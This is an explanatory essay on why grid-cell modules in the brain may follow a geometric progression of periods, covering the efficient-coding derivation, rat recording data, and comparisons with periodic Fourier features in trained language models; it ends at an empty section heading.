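# Grid-cell scale ratios and the frequencies of periodic features in trained neural networks

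## What would a geometric progression of periods look like?

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that help an animal keep track of its position. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice. The lattices come in a few distinct sizes. Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, argued that a brain needs the fewest neurons to cover a given space at a given precision when each size is the same multiple of the next smaller one. Sizes that follow this rule form a geometric progression, such as 80, 40, 20 and 10, where each number is twice the next.

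Artificial neural networks also acquire periodic responses during training. Language models represent numbers partly as waves with periods of 2, 5 or 10. Small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, place the numbers on circles, and models that learn from ordinary text do the same with the months. Like brains, these networks have a limited number of units, so perhaps the need to use them efficiently determines their periods too. Testing this requires knowing what a period is in each kind of system and what other patterns a set of periods might follow.

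### Grid cells and modules

Grid cells are most plentiful in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. *Network mechanisms of grid cells* (Moser, Moser and Roudi, 2014) describes a grid cell's lattice by its spacing, orientation and phase. The spacing is the distance between neighbouring firing points, and it is the cell's period because the response repeats after that distance. The orientation is the direction of the lattice's rows. The phase is the lattice's offset, so two cells that differ only in phase have the same pattern, shifted in position.

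Early recordings captured too few cells at once to show whether grid spacing varied smoothly or in jumps across the brain. *The entorhinal grid map is discretized* (2012) recorded up to 186 grid cells in a single rat and found that they fell into a small number of groups, called modules, each with its own spacing (period) and orientation. The phases of the cells within a module differ enough that at least one cell fires wherever the animal stands.

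A whole module also has a phase at any given moment. If the module's cells are arranged on a ring in order of their offsets, activity moves around the ring as the animal runs along a straight track, and returns to its starting point after one period. The activity's position on the ring is the module's current phase. On an open floor, describing the phase takes two numbers, and *Locations in the Neocortex* describes it as a bump of activity that moves over a rhombus-shaped tile.

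The scale ratio of two adjacent modules is the longer period divided by the shorter, so modules with periods of 60 cm and 40 cm have a scale ratio of 1.5. If the periods in descending order are λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, they form a geometric progression when the ratios λ₁/λ₂, λ₂/λ₃ and so on are all equal. Moser and colleagues give 1.42 as the average ratio in rats, but the individual ratios may still differ.

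### Why one period leaves position open

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, note that a single neuron often responds identically to two different stimuli, and that reading several neurons together can resolve the ambiguity. This doesn't work within a grid module because, as Dorrell and Whittington (2026) point out in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, every cell in a module has the same lattice, so two places one lattice step apart look the same to all of them. Reading more cells from the module would give the animal's position within one repeat of the lattice (its phase) more precisely, but not which repeat it is in.

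Modules with different periods can together reveal position. *Using Grid Cells for Navigation* (Bush, Barry and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with periods of 50, 30 and 20 cm, all at phase zero at the start of a track. At 75 cm, the 50 cm and 30 cm modules are both halfway through a cycle, and the 20 cm module is three quarters through. The 50 cm module's phase alone matches positions of 25, 75, 125, 175, 225 and 275 cm, and further values beyond. Of those below 300 cm, only 75 and 225 also match the 30 cm module's phase. At 225 cm the 20 cm module would be a quarter of the way through its cycle, which leaves only 75 cm. The whole pattern of phases repeats every 300 cm, the lowest common multiple of the three periods, so the code covers a range six times its longest period.

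There are two rather different ways to build a code on this principle, and they call for different periods.

In a residue code, several periods of similar size together identify a value, as remainders do in arithmetic. *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system*, by Burak, Brookings and Fiete, illustrates this with the divisors 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19. Dividing 1,000,000 by each leaves remainders of 1, 10, 0, 9 and 11, and no other number below 1,007,760 leaves the same five remainders. No remainder matters more than another, and the scale ratios are all close to 1.

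In a hierarchical code, long periods remove ambiguity step by step and short periods add precision. Wei and colleagues imagine an animal on an 8 m track that needs to know its position to the nearest metre. Eight neurons could each mark one metre. Alternatively, two neurons could mark the left and right halves of the track, two more could mark the halves of each half, and a last pair could mark the single metres within each quarter. This scheme uses fewer neurons, six in total, in modules with periods of 8, 4 and 2 m. The difference grows with the number of positions. For 1,024 positions, the same scheme takes 20 neurons instead of 1,024.

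On the track, the code's range, the span of values it can tell apart, is 8 m. Its resolution, R, is the range divided by the smallest distinguishable step, here 8. Wei and colleagues derive their constant ratio for the hierarchical code, with the range set equal to the longest period. Burak and colleagues stressed that a residue code can instead reach a vast range with closely spaced periods. So whether a shortage of neurons calls for a geometric progression also depends on how the rest of the brain reads the code.

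### Periodic features in a trained network

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers. For each token, it stores a list of several hundred or several thousand values, called the token's embedding. Training sets the embeddings and the model's other weights. When the model processes a text, each layer computes new values, called activations, from the ones before it. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe the activations as a running total, the residual stream, to which each layer adds the outputs of an attention module and a multilayer perceptron. The attention module brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron transforms the values at one token.

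An embedding is a point in a high-dimensional space. A Fourier feature is a direction in that space, or a pair of directions, along which the point's coordinate varies as a sine or cosine of the encoded quantity, such as the number a token represents. A single wave takes most of its values twice in each cycle, but a sine and a cosine of the same period together trace a circle, as Kriegeskorte and Wei show for two neurons whose tuning curves sit 90 degrees apart. This circle corresponds to a module's ring, and the angle around it is the phase. Like the ring, it cannot distinguish quantities that differ by a whole number of periods, so on a circle of period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 land on the same point. A Fourier feature differs from the brain's code in that it need not belong to any single unit and can be spread over thousands of them.

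Zhou and colleagues show how several waves combine to single out one number. They had a version of the language model GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned on addition, add 15 and 93, then split its scores for the possible answers into waves. A wave of period 2 raises the scores of all even numbers, and a wave of period 520 raises the scores of numbers in a broad range around 108. Neither wave identifies the answer alone, but the sum of the five strongest waves peaks at 108, the right answer. Long periods give the rough size and short periods determine the exact value. The hierarchical code on the 8 m track has a similar split between coarse and fine scales, but this similarity is not yet evidence about the ratios between the periods.

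The usual tool for finding such waves is the discrete Fourier transform. It needs an ordered list of inputs, such as the numbers from 0 to 999 or the twelve months. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, apply it to number embeddings. Written with cosines and sines, the power P of the wave that completes k cycles over the list is:

$$P(k) = \frac{1}{N}\left( \Big\| \sum_{n} \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k n}{N}\Big)\, e(n) \Big\|^2 + \Big\| \sum_{n} \sin\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k n}{N}\Big)\, e(n) \Big\|^2 \right)$$

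Here e(n) is the embedding of the number n, N is the length of the list, k is a whole number from 0 to N − 1, and the frequency is k/N. The formula multiplies each embedding by a cosine wave of that frequency and adds up the results, then does the same with a sine wave. The terms reinforce one another if the embeddings rise and fall in step with either wave, and mostly cancel otherwise. Adding the squared lengths of the two sums and dividing by N gives the power at that frequency. A spectral spike is a frequency whose power is well above its neighbours'. For example, a spike at frequency 1/10 means that something in the embeddings repeats every ten numbers.

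The transform measures only periods equal to N divided by a whole number. For the months, these are 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2. For 0 to 999, they are 1000, 500, 333.3, 250 and so on down to 2. The short periods are close together, but there are none between 1000 and 500. If a network had periods of 1000 and 704, a ratio of 1.42, the second would appear as a smear across neighbouring frequencies instead of a clean spike. Researchers therefore choose the list of numbers with some care. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, used 360 numbers because 360 has so many divisors.

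A linear probe avoids the restriction. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on a network's activations to test what can be read from them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fitted sine and cosine probes to the language model Llama-3.1-8B for every whole-number period up to 150.

### Four ways to space a set of periods

| Spacing | Example periods | Scale ratios |
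|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 80, 40, 20, 10 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Harmonic | 12, 6, 4, 3 | 2, 1.5, 1.33 |
| Decimal | 20, 10, 5, 2 | 2, 2, 2.5 |
| Irregular | 8.07, 3.23, 2.76, 2.69, 2.17 | 2.5, 1.17, 1.02, 1.24 |

A geometric progression starts from some period c and divides by the same ratio r each time, giving c, c/r, c/r², and so on. These periods are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. The ratio can be any number above 1, and 2 is a convenient example.

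A harmonic series has periods c, c/2, c/3, c/4 and so on. Its frequencies are whole-number multiples of one base frequency, so they are evenly spaced on a linear axis, and the ratios between successive periods shrink towards 1. The months are the standard case. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that the months' embeddings vary as sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles per year.

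Periods based on the decimal system can look like a geometric progression. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe numbers inside three language models with a straight line plus waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They chose 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because they assumed a base-10 number system would favour it. Feucht and colleagues recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 with their probes. The average ratio between successive periods in this set is 2.19. A geometric progression from 2 to 100 with that ratio would run 2, 4.4, 9.6, 20.9, 45.7, 100, and the recovered periods differ from these values by no more than about 13 per cent. The decimal set can be recognised by its ratios, 2.5, 2, 2, 2.5 and 2, which follow the pattern of common coin and banknote denominations.

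The irregular example comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network relied on five frequencies, with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles per 113 numbers, and the periods in the table are 113 divided by each. The random starting weights may explain the irregular spacing. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues prove for a simplified network that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that these weights largely determine which one wins.

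With only a few periods, the categories are hard to tell apart. Two periods give only one ratio, which is trivially "constant", so a test needs at least three periods and would be weak even then. Periods of 12, 6 and 3 are all possible for the months and form a perfect geometric progression, so anyone who overlooked the wave of period 4 would report one. Decimal and harmonic spacing also overlap. Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers without being a pure wave, such as the last digit, has power at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Spikes at 10, 5 and 2 may therefore all come from one repeating pattern rather than from three separately learned periods.

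### The ratio and its cause

Measuring the periods in a trained network can show whether they keep a constant scale ratio, but a constant ratio would not be enough to show that economy of resources is the reason for it. In the grid-cell argument, economy means using the fewest neurons possible for a fixed range and resolution. To apply that argument to an artificial network, one would have to show that training came under similar pressure and that the pressure set the periods.

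A ratio fails this test if a designer chose it. The number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) has sixteen periods by default, from 0.001 to 1,000,000,000,000, each ten times the one before. These periods form an exact geometric progression, but training played no part in producing it. Models of the brain can have the same weakness. Dorrell and Whittington observe that some networks that simulate grid cells have several modules only because their builders put them there at the start.

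Inheritance from the data is harder to spot, because training does produce the periods. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number appears in a large body of text and took the Fourier transform of the counts, without using a network. The transform had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. A network that reflects those counts will show the same spikes regardless of how many units it has. Karkada and colleagues make a similar case for the months. How often two months appear near each other in text depends, to a good approximation, only on the time between them, and they prove that this symmetry alone forces the embeddings into waves at whole-number frequencies. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those among musical chords. In this account, scarcity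 affects only how many waves the embedding keeps. An embedding with fewer dimensions would keep fewer waves, at the same frequencies as before.

Periods can carry over from one task to another. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 with its ordinary base-10 number features, then converting 14 to February. The problem has a natural period of 12, but the model does the addition with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Someone who measured these periods without knowing about the shared addition mechanism could easily come up with a false explanation for why they suit the calendar.

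Evidence for economy would therefore have to come from a network whose periods could change during training, and from data that did not already contain the ratio. The evidence would be stronger if changing the range, the resolution or the number of units available shifted the periods as the theory predicts.

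## Why does efficient coding predict a constant ratio between grid scales?

On the 8 m track that Wei and colleagues imagined, six grid cells in three modules could encode position as well as eight place cells, which are neurons that each fire in a single place. They halved the period from each module to the next as an illustration, but a ratio of 3, or a large first step followed by smaller ones, might have required fewer neurons. To find the arrangement that used the fewest, they fixed the range and resolution and let the number of modules and all the periods vary.

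### What a module costs

The calculation starts on a straight track. Module i has period λᵢ, and each of its cells fires over a stretch of width lᵢ, called its field, once in every period. Between them, the fields must cover the whole period. If they lay end to end, this would take λᵢ/lᵢ cells. The longest module on the 8 m track has a period of 8 m and fields 4 m wide, so it has two cells. Real neurons are noisy, and a brain may want several of them to respond at each point. If d cells respond at each point, the module contains

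$$n_i = d\,\frac{\lambda_i}{l_i}$$

cells. Wei and colleagues call d the coverage factor and give it the same value in every module.

The best field width depends on how the rest of the brain decodes grid-cell activity. The simplest decoder, winner-take-all, uses only the most active cell in each module and places the animal somewhere inside one of that cell's fields. It cannot locate the animal more finely than the width of the narrowest fields, which are in the last module, so the resolution R is the longest period divided by that width, λ₁/lₘ.

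Wide fields are cheap, but they can leave the position ambiguous. Suppose the longest module places the animal between 0 and 4 m, and the next module has a period of 3 m and fields 1.5 m wide. A cell in the second module that fires from 0 to 1.5 m fires again from 3 to 4.5 m. Both stretches overlap the first 4 m, so the animal could be in either. With a period of 4 m, the cell would have only one field there. To rule out such cases, a field can be no wider than the next module's period:

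$$l_i \le \lambda_{i+1}$$

This puts a floor under the cost of each module. Since lᵢ is at most λᵢ₊₁, the number of cells per unit of coverage, λᵢ/lᵢ, is at least λᵢ/λᵢ₊₁, which is the scale ratio rᵢ. The cheapest code sits exactly on the floor, with every field as wide as the next period. The last module has no successor, so Wei and colleagues define its ratio as its own period divided by its field width. The total number of cells and the resolution are then

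$$N = d\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i, \qquad R = \prod_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

The product of the ratios equals the longest period divided by the width of the narrowest field, because the periods in between cancel when λ₁/λ₂ is multiplied by λ₂/λ₃ and so on. On the 8 m track, with one cell responding at each point, the three ratios are each 2, so their sum gives six cells and their product gives eight positions.

### Why the ratios come out equal

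The costs of the modules add, while their contributions to resolution multiply. Take two modules whose ratios must multiply to 16. Ratios of 2 and 8 cost 10d cells, and ratios of 4 and 4 cost 8d. The same holds for any two unequal ratios a and b. Replacing both with their geometric mean, √(ab), leaves the product unchanged and saves

$$a + b - 2\sqrt{ab} = \left(\sqrt{a} - \sqrt{b}\right)^2$$

units of cost, which is more than zero unless a and b are equal. So as long as any two ratios differ, a cheaper code with the same resolution exists. In the cheapest code they are all the same, and the periods form a geometric progression.

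Wei and colleagues prove this with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and again with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for finding a minimum under a constraint. The second proof has a simple interpretation. Raising any ratio by a small amount takes the same number of extra cells in every module, but it increases the resolution by a fraction proportional to 1/rᵢ. Extra cells therefore increase resolution most in the module with the smallest ratio, so shifting cells between modules can improve resolution until all the ratios are equal.

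### Why the ratio is e

Equal ratios could still be large or small. If each is r, then m modules give a resolution of rᵐ, so reaching R takes log_r R modules. The number of cells becomes

$$N = d\,r\log_r R = d\,\ln R\;\frac{r}{\ln r}$$

A small ratio needs many modules with few cells in each, and a large ratio needs few modules with many cells. The costs for R = 1000 are:

| Scale ratio r | Modules, log_r 1000 | Cells divided by d |
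|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17.0 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| e ≈ 2.718 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 18.9 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 30.0 |

The derivative of r/ln r is (ln r − 1)/(ln r)². It is zero when ln r = 1, so the minimum is at r = e, the base of natural logarithms. The coverage factor and the resolution multiply the whole expression, so they change how many cells the animal needs but not the best ratio.

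A brain can't have 6.9 modules, so the number has to be rounded. For R = 1000, seven modules with a ratio of 2.68 need 18.8d cells, the same as the ideal to one decimal place, and six modules with a ratio of 3.16 need 19.0d. Rounding matters more when R is small. Six cells can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 positions if they are split into three pairs, but 3 × 3 = 9 if they are split into two groups of three. Wei and colleagues show that the best ratio approaches e as the resolution grows.

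Since each field is as wide as the next period, this model also predicts that a module's period is e times its field width. This prediction is less robust than the ratio between periods, because in other winner-take-all schemes the uncertainty about position might be half a field or two fields, depending on the noise and on how many cells overlap. When Wei and colleagues set the uncertainty to an arbitrary multiple of the field width, they still find a ratio of e between periods, but the ratio of period to field width depends on the multiple.

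### The cheapest number base

The expression r log_r R also appears in an older puzzle about which number base is most efficient. A larger base needs fewer digits but more symbols. American Scientist's *Third Base* (2001) compares bases by multiplying the base by the number of digits, with a smaller product being better. Writing every number from 0 to 999,999 takes six digits in base 10 (a product of 60), 20 in base 2 (40), and 13 in base 3 (39). A hypothetical base e would take 14 digits (about 38.06). Base 3 usually has the smallest product of any whole-number base because 3 is the whole number nearest to e.

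In the grid code, each module corresponds to a digit, its cells to the symbols that digit can take, and the scale ratio to the base. The module with the longest period gives the leading digit. A set of place cells is like a number system with a base so large that every number has a single digit, with one symbol for each position. The scale ratio doesn't have to be a whole number like an everyday base, so a brain could use e.

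Multiplying the base by the number of digits measures the hardware needed only if an extra symbol takes as much hardware as an extra digit. Engineers at Moscow State University built a base-3 computer, Setun, whose numbers had 18 digits. The product for Setun is 54, compared with 58 for the 29 binary digits that would cover the same range. But each of Setun's digits occupied two magnetic cores, which could have held two binary digits, so the machine used 36 cores per number where 29 would have been enough. The grid-cell result likewise requires a cell to take the same resources whichever module it belongs to.

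### Two dimensions

Rats usually explore floors rather than tracks. On a floor, each field is a disc of diameter lᵢ and the lattice repeats in tiles, so the number of cells in a module depends on the area of a tile divided by the area of a field. For a lattice with spacing λᵢ, the number grows as (λᵢ/lᵢ)². It also depends on the lattice's shape, because a triangular lattice's tile has 0.87 times the area of a square lattice's tile at the same spacing.

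Position is ambiguous if a cell in the next module has more than one field inside a disc of diameter lᵢ. Wei and colleagues treat this as a circle-packing problem, with a disc of diameter lᵢ around every point of the next module's lattice. If no two discs overlap, no two fields of that cell are close enough to cause ambiguity. The number of cells is smallest when the discs fill as much of the floor as possible, and the densest way to pack equal circles is the triangular lattice. It fills about 91 per cent of the floor, while a square lattice fills 79 per cent and would need about 15 per cent more cells. The argument thus gives a reason for the grid's shape as well as its sizes.

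With the lattice settled, the cost and the resolution are

$$N = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,d\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i^2, \qquad R_2 = \prod_{i=1}^{m} r_i^2$$

where R₂ counts the patches of floor that the code can tell apart. This is the one-dimensional problem with r² in place of r. The minimum therefore lies at r² = e, or r = √e ≈ 1.65. Each module still divides the remaining region into about e parts, but the parts are now areas, and their widths shrink only by the square root.

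The same reasoning gives a ratio of the nth root of e in n dimensions, or about 1.40 for a flying animal, which moves in three. *GridPE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) derives a ratio from a similar efficiency argument and builds it into the part of an artificial network that encodes position.

The theory also predicts how many modules an animal needs. Wei and colleagues suppose that a rat must navigate a square 10 m on a side with a precision of about 10 cm, its own body size. The square contains 10,000 patches of that size. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so the rat needs roughly ten modules. Doubling the side of the square would add only one or two more.

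### A decoder that uses every cell

Because a winner-take-all decoder discards most of the available information, Wei and colleagues repeat the calculation for the opposite extreme, a probabilistic decoder that combines the activity of all the cells. Each module's activity gives a likelihood, a curve that shows how well each position would account for that activity. For a module with many cells, the curve is close to a row of bell-shaped bumps one period apart, each with a width (standard deviation) of σᵢ. The decoder multiplies the curves of all the modules. The bumps coincide at the animal's true position and mostly don't overlap elsewhere, so one central peak remains.

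The number of cells in a module is now proportional to λᵢ/σᵢ, because narrower bumps require more cells. Ambiguity adds to the overall uncertainty about position, which the decoder must reduce to a fixed level, so there is no separate rule against ambiguity.

Suppose the modules with longer periods have already narrowed the estimate of the animal's position to a single bell curve of width δ. The next module's central bump sharpens that curve, but its neighbouring bumps, one period away on either side, overlap the tails and leave small extra peaks, called side lobes, at places where the animal isn't. A larger scale ratio narrows the central peak, so fewer modules are needed. But it also moves the neighbouring bumps inward, where the bell curve is higher, which makes the side lobes grow.

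The factor by which one module reduces the uncertainty captures both effects:

$$\rho = \sqrt{1+\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}}\;\Bigg/\;\sqrt{1+\frac{(\lambda/\sigma)^2}{1+\sigma^2/\delta^2}\sum_{n} n^2\,\pi_n}$$

Here πₙ is the share of probability left in the bump n periods from the centre, and it is proportional to exp(−n²λ²/2(σ² + δ²)). The numerator measures the sharpening, and the denominator measures the damage from side lobes. The problem is again symmetric between modules, so Wei and colleagues look for a solution in which all modules have the same proportions and check that it is an optimum. In that solution, ρ equals the scale ratio. A numerical search finds the minimum at a ratio of about 2.3, with a period 9.1 times the width σ.

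At this optimum, the nearest side lobes each hold only about 0.13 per cent of the central peak's probability, but without side lobes the same module would reduce the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 2.3. They have this effect because the standard deviation depends on squared distance, which gives errors of a whole period a large weight. The winner-take-all model has no side lobes because its fields have sharp edges, and this allows the larger ratio of e.

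In two dimensions, the probabilistic decoder's best ratio is about 1.44, again with a triangular lattice. This is a little below the square root of 2.3 (about 1.52), probably because six bumps surround the central one, instead of the two in one dimension.

Mathis, Herz and Stemmler had already derived a geometric progression in 2012 using Fisher information, which measures how sharply the cells' responses change with position. Wei and colleagues object that this measure can greatly overstate the precision of cells with several fields, because it ignores confusion between distant places. To prevent such confusion, Mathis and colleagues had to limit the scale ratio by hand, and the optimal ratio was then equal to that limit. In the probabilistic decoder, the side lobes limit the ratio, so the optimum can be calculated without setting a limit by hand.

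The model also gives an estimate of the total number of cells needed. A rat running at 50 cm per second covers a centimetre in a fiftieth of a second, during which a cell that fires ten times a second emits a fifth of a spike on average. Wei and colleagues assume that the number of cells needed is inversely proportional to this average, which gives a factor of 5. In two dimensions the best period is 5.3 times σ, so ten modules need about 10 × 5 × 5.3², or 1,400 cells. If the cells' noise is correlated, the figure could be ten times higher. Wei and colleagues estimate that each of the two relevant layers of the rat's entorhinal cortex has 5,000 to 10,000 grid cells. This is within the predicted range, but the range is so wide that the match is only weak evidence for the model.

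### A flat optimum

Ratios somewhat away from the optimum are nearly as efficient. In two dimensions, Wei and colleagues find that a winner-take-all code needs at most 5 per cent more neurons than the minimum at any ratio from 1.43 to 1.96. For the probabilistic decoder, the range is 1.28 to 1.66. Any ratio from 1.43 to 1.66 is therefore nearly optimal for both decoders, even though the winner-take-all decoder ignores almost all the information that the probabilistic one uses. This overlap makes the prediction robust, but it also means that the scale ratio is weak evidence about which decoder a brain has.

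Wei and colleagues take the flat optimum as a reason to expect modest variation in the ratio within and between animals. The flat optimum also means that economy only weakly favours a geometric progression. If the ratios within one animal alternated between 1.41 and 1.92 instead of all being 1.65, each pair of ratios would give the same resolution as before, and the code would need just under 5 per cent more neurons in the winner-take-all model.

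The same is true of the decimal periods that Feucht and colleagues recovered from a language model. If a one-dimensional grid code used the periods 100, 50, 20, 10, 5 and 2 to tell apart the whole numbers in a range of 100, its ratios would be 2, 2.5, 2, 2, 2.5 and 2, which add up to 13. Six equal ratios would add up to 12.9, and the theoretical minimum is 12.5. The decimal periods, which come from counting on fingers, are therefore within 4 per cent of the minimum.

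If an animal's ratios turned out to be nearly identical, the small savings in neurons would be unlikely to explain such precision, and brain development might explain it better. Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2013), in *The Sense of Place*, an earlier version of the theory, point out that a simple growth rule could produce a geometric progression. For example, a signalling chemical whose concentration falls exponentially along the entorhinal cortex could make each module's scale a fixed multiple of its neighbour's. They count this in the theory's favour because it would make the efficient code easy to evolve. But such a rule would produce a constant ratio whether or not that ratio saved any neurons.

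### What the derivation takes for granted

The quantity to be minimized is the number of neurons. In the 2013 version, Wei and colleagues note that minimizing any quantity that always rises with the total number of neurons gives the same optimum, even if each added neuron raises it by a different amount. Minimizing something else, such as the number of spikes or connections, could give a different optimum.

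The cells must also be noisy. If they were perfectly reliable, two cells with sine and cosine responses would give the exact phase within a period. If that period covered the whole range, the animal would know its exact position and need no further modules. With noisy cells, greater precision requires more neurons. The probabilistic calculation also assumes that the noise is similar across a module and only weakly correlated between cells.

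Another assumption is that the code's range equals its longest period. The periods in this theory could cover a longer range, as they do in a residue code. Wei and colleagues tested this with four simulated modules at a ratio of 2.7. With the usual bump widths, positions beyond the longest period became ambiguous. When they made the bumps about three times narrower, the code worked over at least three times the longest period in each direction, but this took about three times as many cells per module. Without a fixed range, the case for a particular ratio is much weaker. Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018), in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, found that even randomly chosen periods come close to the greatest possible range with a realistic number of noisy modules.

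The derivation also requires each module to resolve its ambiguity using only the modules with longer periods. A residue code has no such rule. Wei and colleagues defend the rule on anatomical grounds. Each stretch of the entorhinal cortex sends its output to a matching stretch of the hippocampus, so a given place cell receives input from perhaps a quarter of the grid system and may not have every module available. The two kinds of code should also fail differently when a module is lost. In a hierarchical code, losing the module with the longest period would make an animal confuse places far apart, while losing the one with the shortest period would only make it less precise. In a residue code, losing any module would cause confusions at many distances.

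Equal coverage is the easiest assumption to relax. In two dimensions, if the noise is only weakly correlated, the coverage factor cancels out, so modules can differ in coverage without changing the best ratio. In one or three dimensions, different coverage would change the ratios between the modules concerned. When coverage and ratios are both equal, every module has the same number of cells. *An efficient coding theory for a dynamic trajectory predicts non-uniform allocation* drops that restriction by accounting for the animal's movement while its brain reads the code, and predicts modules with different numbers of cells.

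Finally, the calculation assumes that cells fire periodically and belong to modules. Dorrell and Whittington argue that efficiency alone doesn't produce these properties. With enough neurons, several natural measures of coding quality favour place cells, and making all the cells in a module share one lattice harms the code. They attribute the shared lattice to path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements. If every cell in a module has the same lattice, the currently active cell and the direction of the next step are enough to determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is.

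## Do the brain's grid scales keep a constant ratio?

According to the economy argument, the best scale ratio on an open floor is about 1.65 for a winner-take-all decoder and 1.44 for a probabilistic one, and the ratio should be the same between every pair of neighbouring modules. The ratios measured in rats are fairly close to these predictions. It is much less certain that the ratio stays constant within an animal, mainly because researchers have recorded more than three modules in only a few rats.

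### The measured ratios

In 2007, Barry and colleagues recorded grid cells at three points along the entorhinal cortex of rats and found periods of about 1, 1.7 and 2.5 times the smallest. *The entorhinal grid map is discretized* (Stensola and colleagues, 2012) reports a larger data set, with up to 186 grid cells recorded in one rat. Wei and colleagues reanalysed both and found a mean scale ratio of 1.64 (standard deviation 0.09) in Barry's data and 1.42 (standard deviation 0.17) in Stensola's. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (Kang and Balasubramanian, 2019) adds a third data set and gives the range of the individual ratios in each.

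| Recordings | Pairs of modules | Mean ratio | Individual ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry and colleagues | 6 | 1.64 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| Stensola and colleagues | 24 | 1.42 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Third data set | 11 | 1.56 | 1.2 to 2.0 |

All three means fall in or very near the range where both decoders are close to their optimum. The first mean almost exactly matches the winner-take-all prediction and the second almost exactly matches the probabilistic one, but these matches can't both be strong evidence for their decoders, since rats in different laboratories presumably use the same one. These two means differ by more than four standard errors if every pair of modules is treated as independent, but that figure is rough because neighbouring pairs in one animal share a module. Sampling at only three points could also have missed a module in some of the earlier rats, which would make a measured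 ratio too large.

The simple winner-take-all model predicts that the grid period is 1.65 times the width of a firing field, although other versions of the model allow other values. Wei and colleagues cite a separate study in mice that fits the 1.65 prediction well. The ratio was 1.63 in normal mice and 1.66 in mice that lacked an ion channel called HCN1. The mice without HCN1 had longer periods, so their firing fields were wider in proportion.

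The evidence for a constant ratio is weaker. According to Kang and Balasubramanian, the ratio in Stensola and colleagues' data, averaged across animals, is the same for the smallest pair of modules as for the largest, while the average difference in scale, in centimetres, changes. A geometric progression would produce this pattern, but so would ratios that vary considerably without consistently rising or falling as scale increases. Individual ratios from 1.1 to 1.8 suggest that they do vary. Towse, Barry and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal configurations of spatial scale for grid cell firing under noise*, thought it unclear whether the progression was precise or "just a rough approximation".

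Each animal provides little evidence on this question because it yields only a few ratios. Stensola and colleagues found at most four or five modules per animal, in recordings that spanned up to half the length of the entorhinal cortex. Khona, Chandra and Fiete, in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (*Nature*, 2025), point out that many experiments with more than one module have only two, which gives a single ratio. They searched the literature for rats with at least 50 recorded grid cells in at least three modules and found only three rats, all from Stensola and colleagues. Each had four modules, and therefore three ratios.

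Newer electrodes have increased the number of grid cells recorded far more than the number of modules. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* uses recordings that Gardner and colleagues made with Neuropixels probes, which carry many recording sites on a thin shank. One rat yielded 163 grid cells in two modules, and another yielded 140 in a single module. The third yielded about 500 grid cells in each of two sessions, but they came from only three modules, which give two ratios between successive modules.

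### A module's period is an average

Cells within a grid module have different periods, which limits how precisely the ratio between two modules can be defined. *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules enhances encoding* (Redman et al., 2025) reports these differences in the Neuropixels recordings. In one module, the 74 cells with the clearest lattices had periods from 65 to 90 cm and orientations from 2 to 9 degrees.

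Some of this spread must be measurement error. To estimate how much, Redman and colleagues cut each recording into 30-second pieces, randomly split the pieces into two halves, and measured every cell's lattice separately in each half. If the differences between cells were only noise, a cell's two measurements would differ from each other as much as they differed from its neighbours' measurements. For about four fifths of the 420 cells that met their criteria, from eight modules, orientation differed more between the cell and its neighbours than between the cell's own two measurements. Periods showed the same pattern.

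The longest period in that module is 1.38 times the shortest, which is about the typical ratio between modules. Modules can still form distinct clusters because these are the extremes, but a module's period has to be an average over its cells, which is precise when there are many of them. If the periods in a module had a standard deviation of 5 cm, the average of five cells would be uncertain by more than 2 cm, or about 3 per cent for a module with a period of 75 cm. That uncertainty would make it hard to distinguish a ratio of 1.33 from one of 1.37.

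The variation also contradicts the economy argument's assumption that only a second module can resolve ambiguity in a small space. Cells with slightly different periods fall out of alignment over distance, so their pattern of activity changes slightly from one lattice step to the next. In simulations of a box 1.5 m on a side, Redman and colleagues could locate an animal to within about 20 cm from 1,024 such cells in a single module. When the lattices were identical, adding cells barely helped. The team also found that combining modules still gives a more precise position.

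### Other routes to a ratio near 1.5

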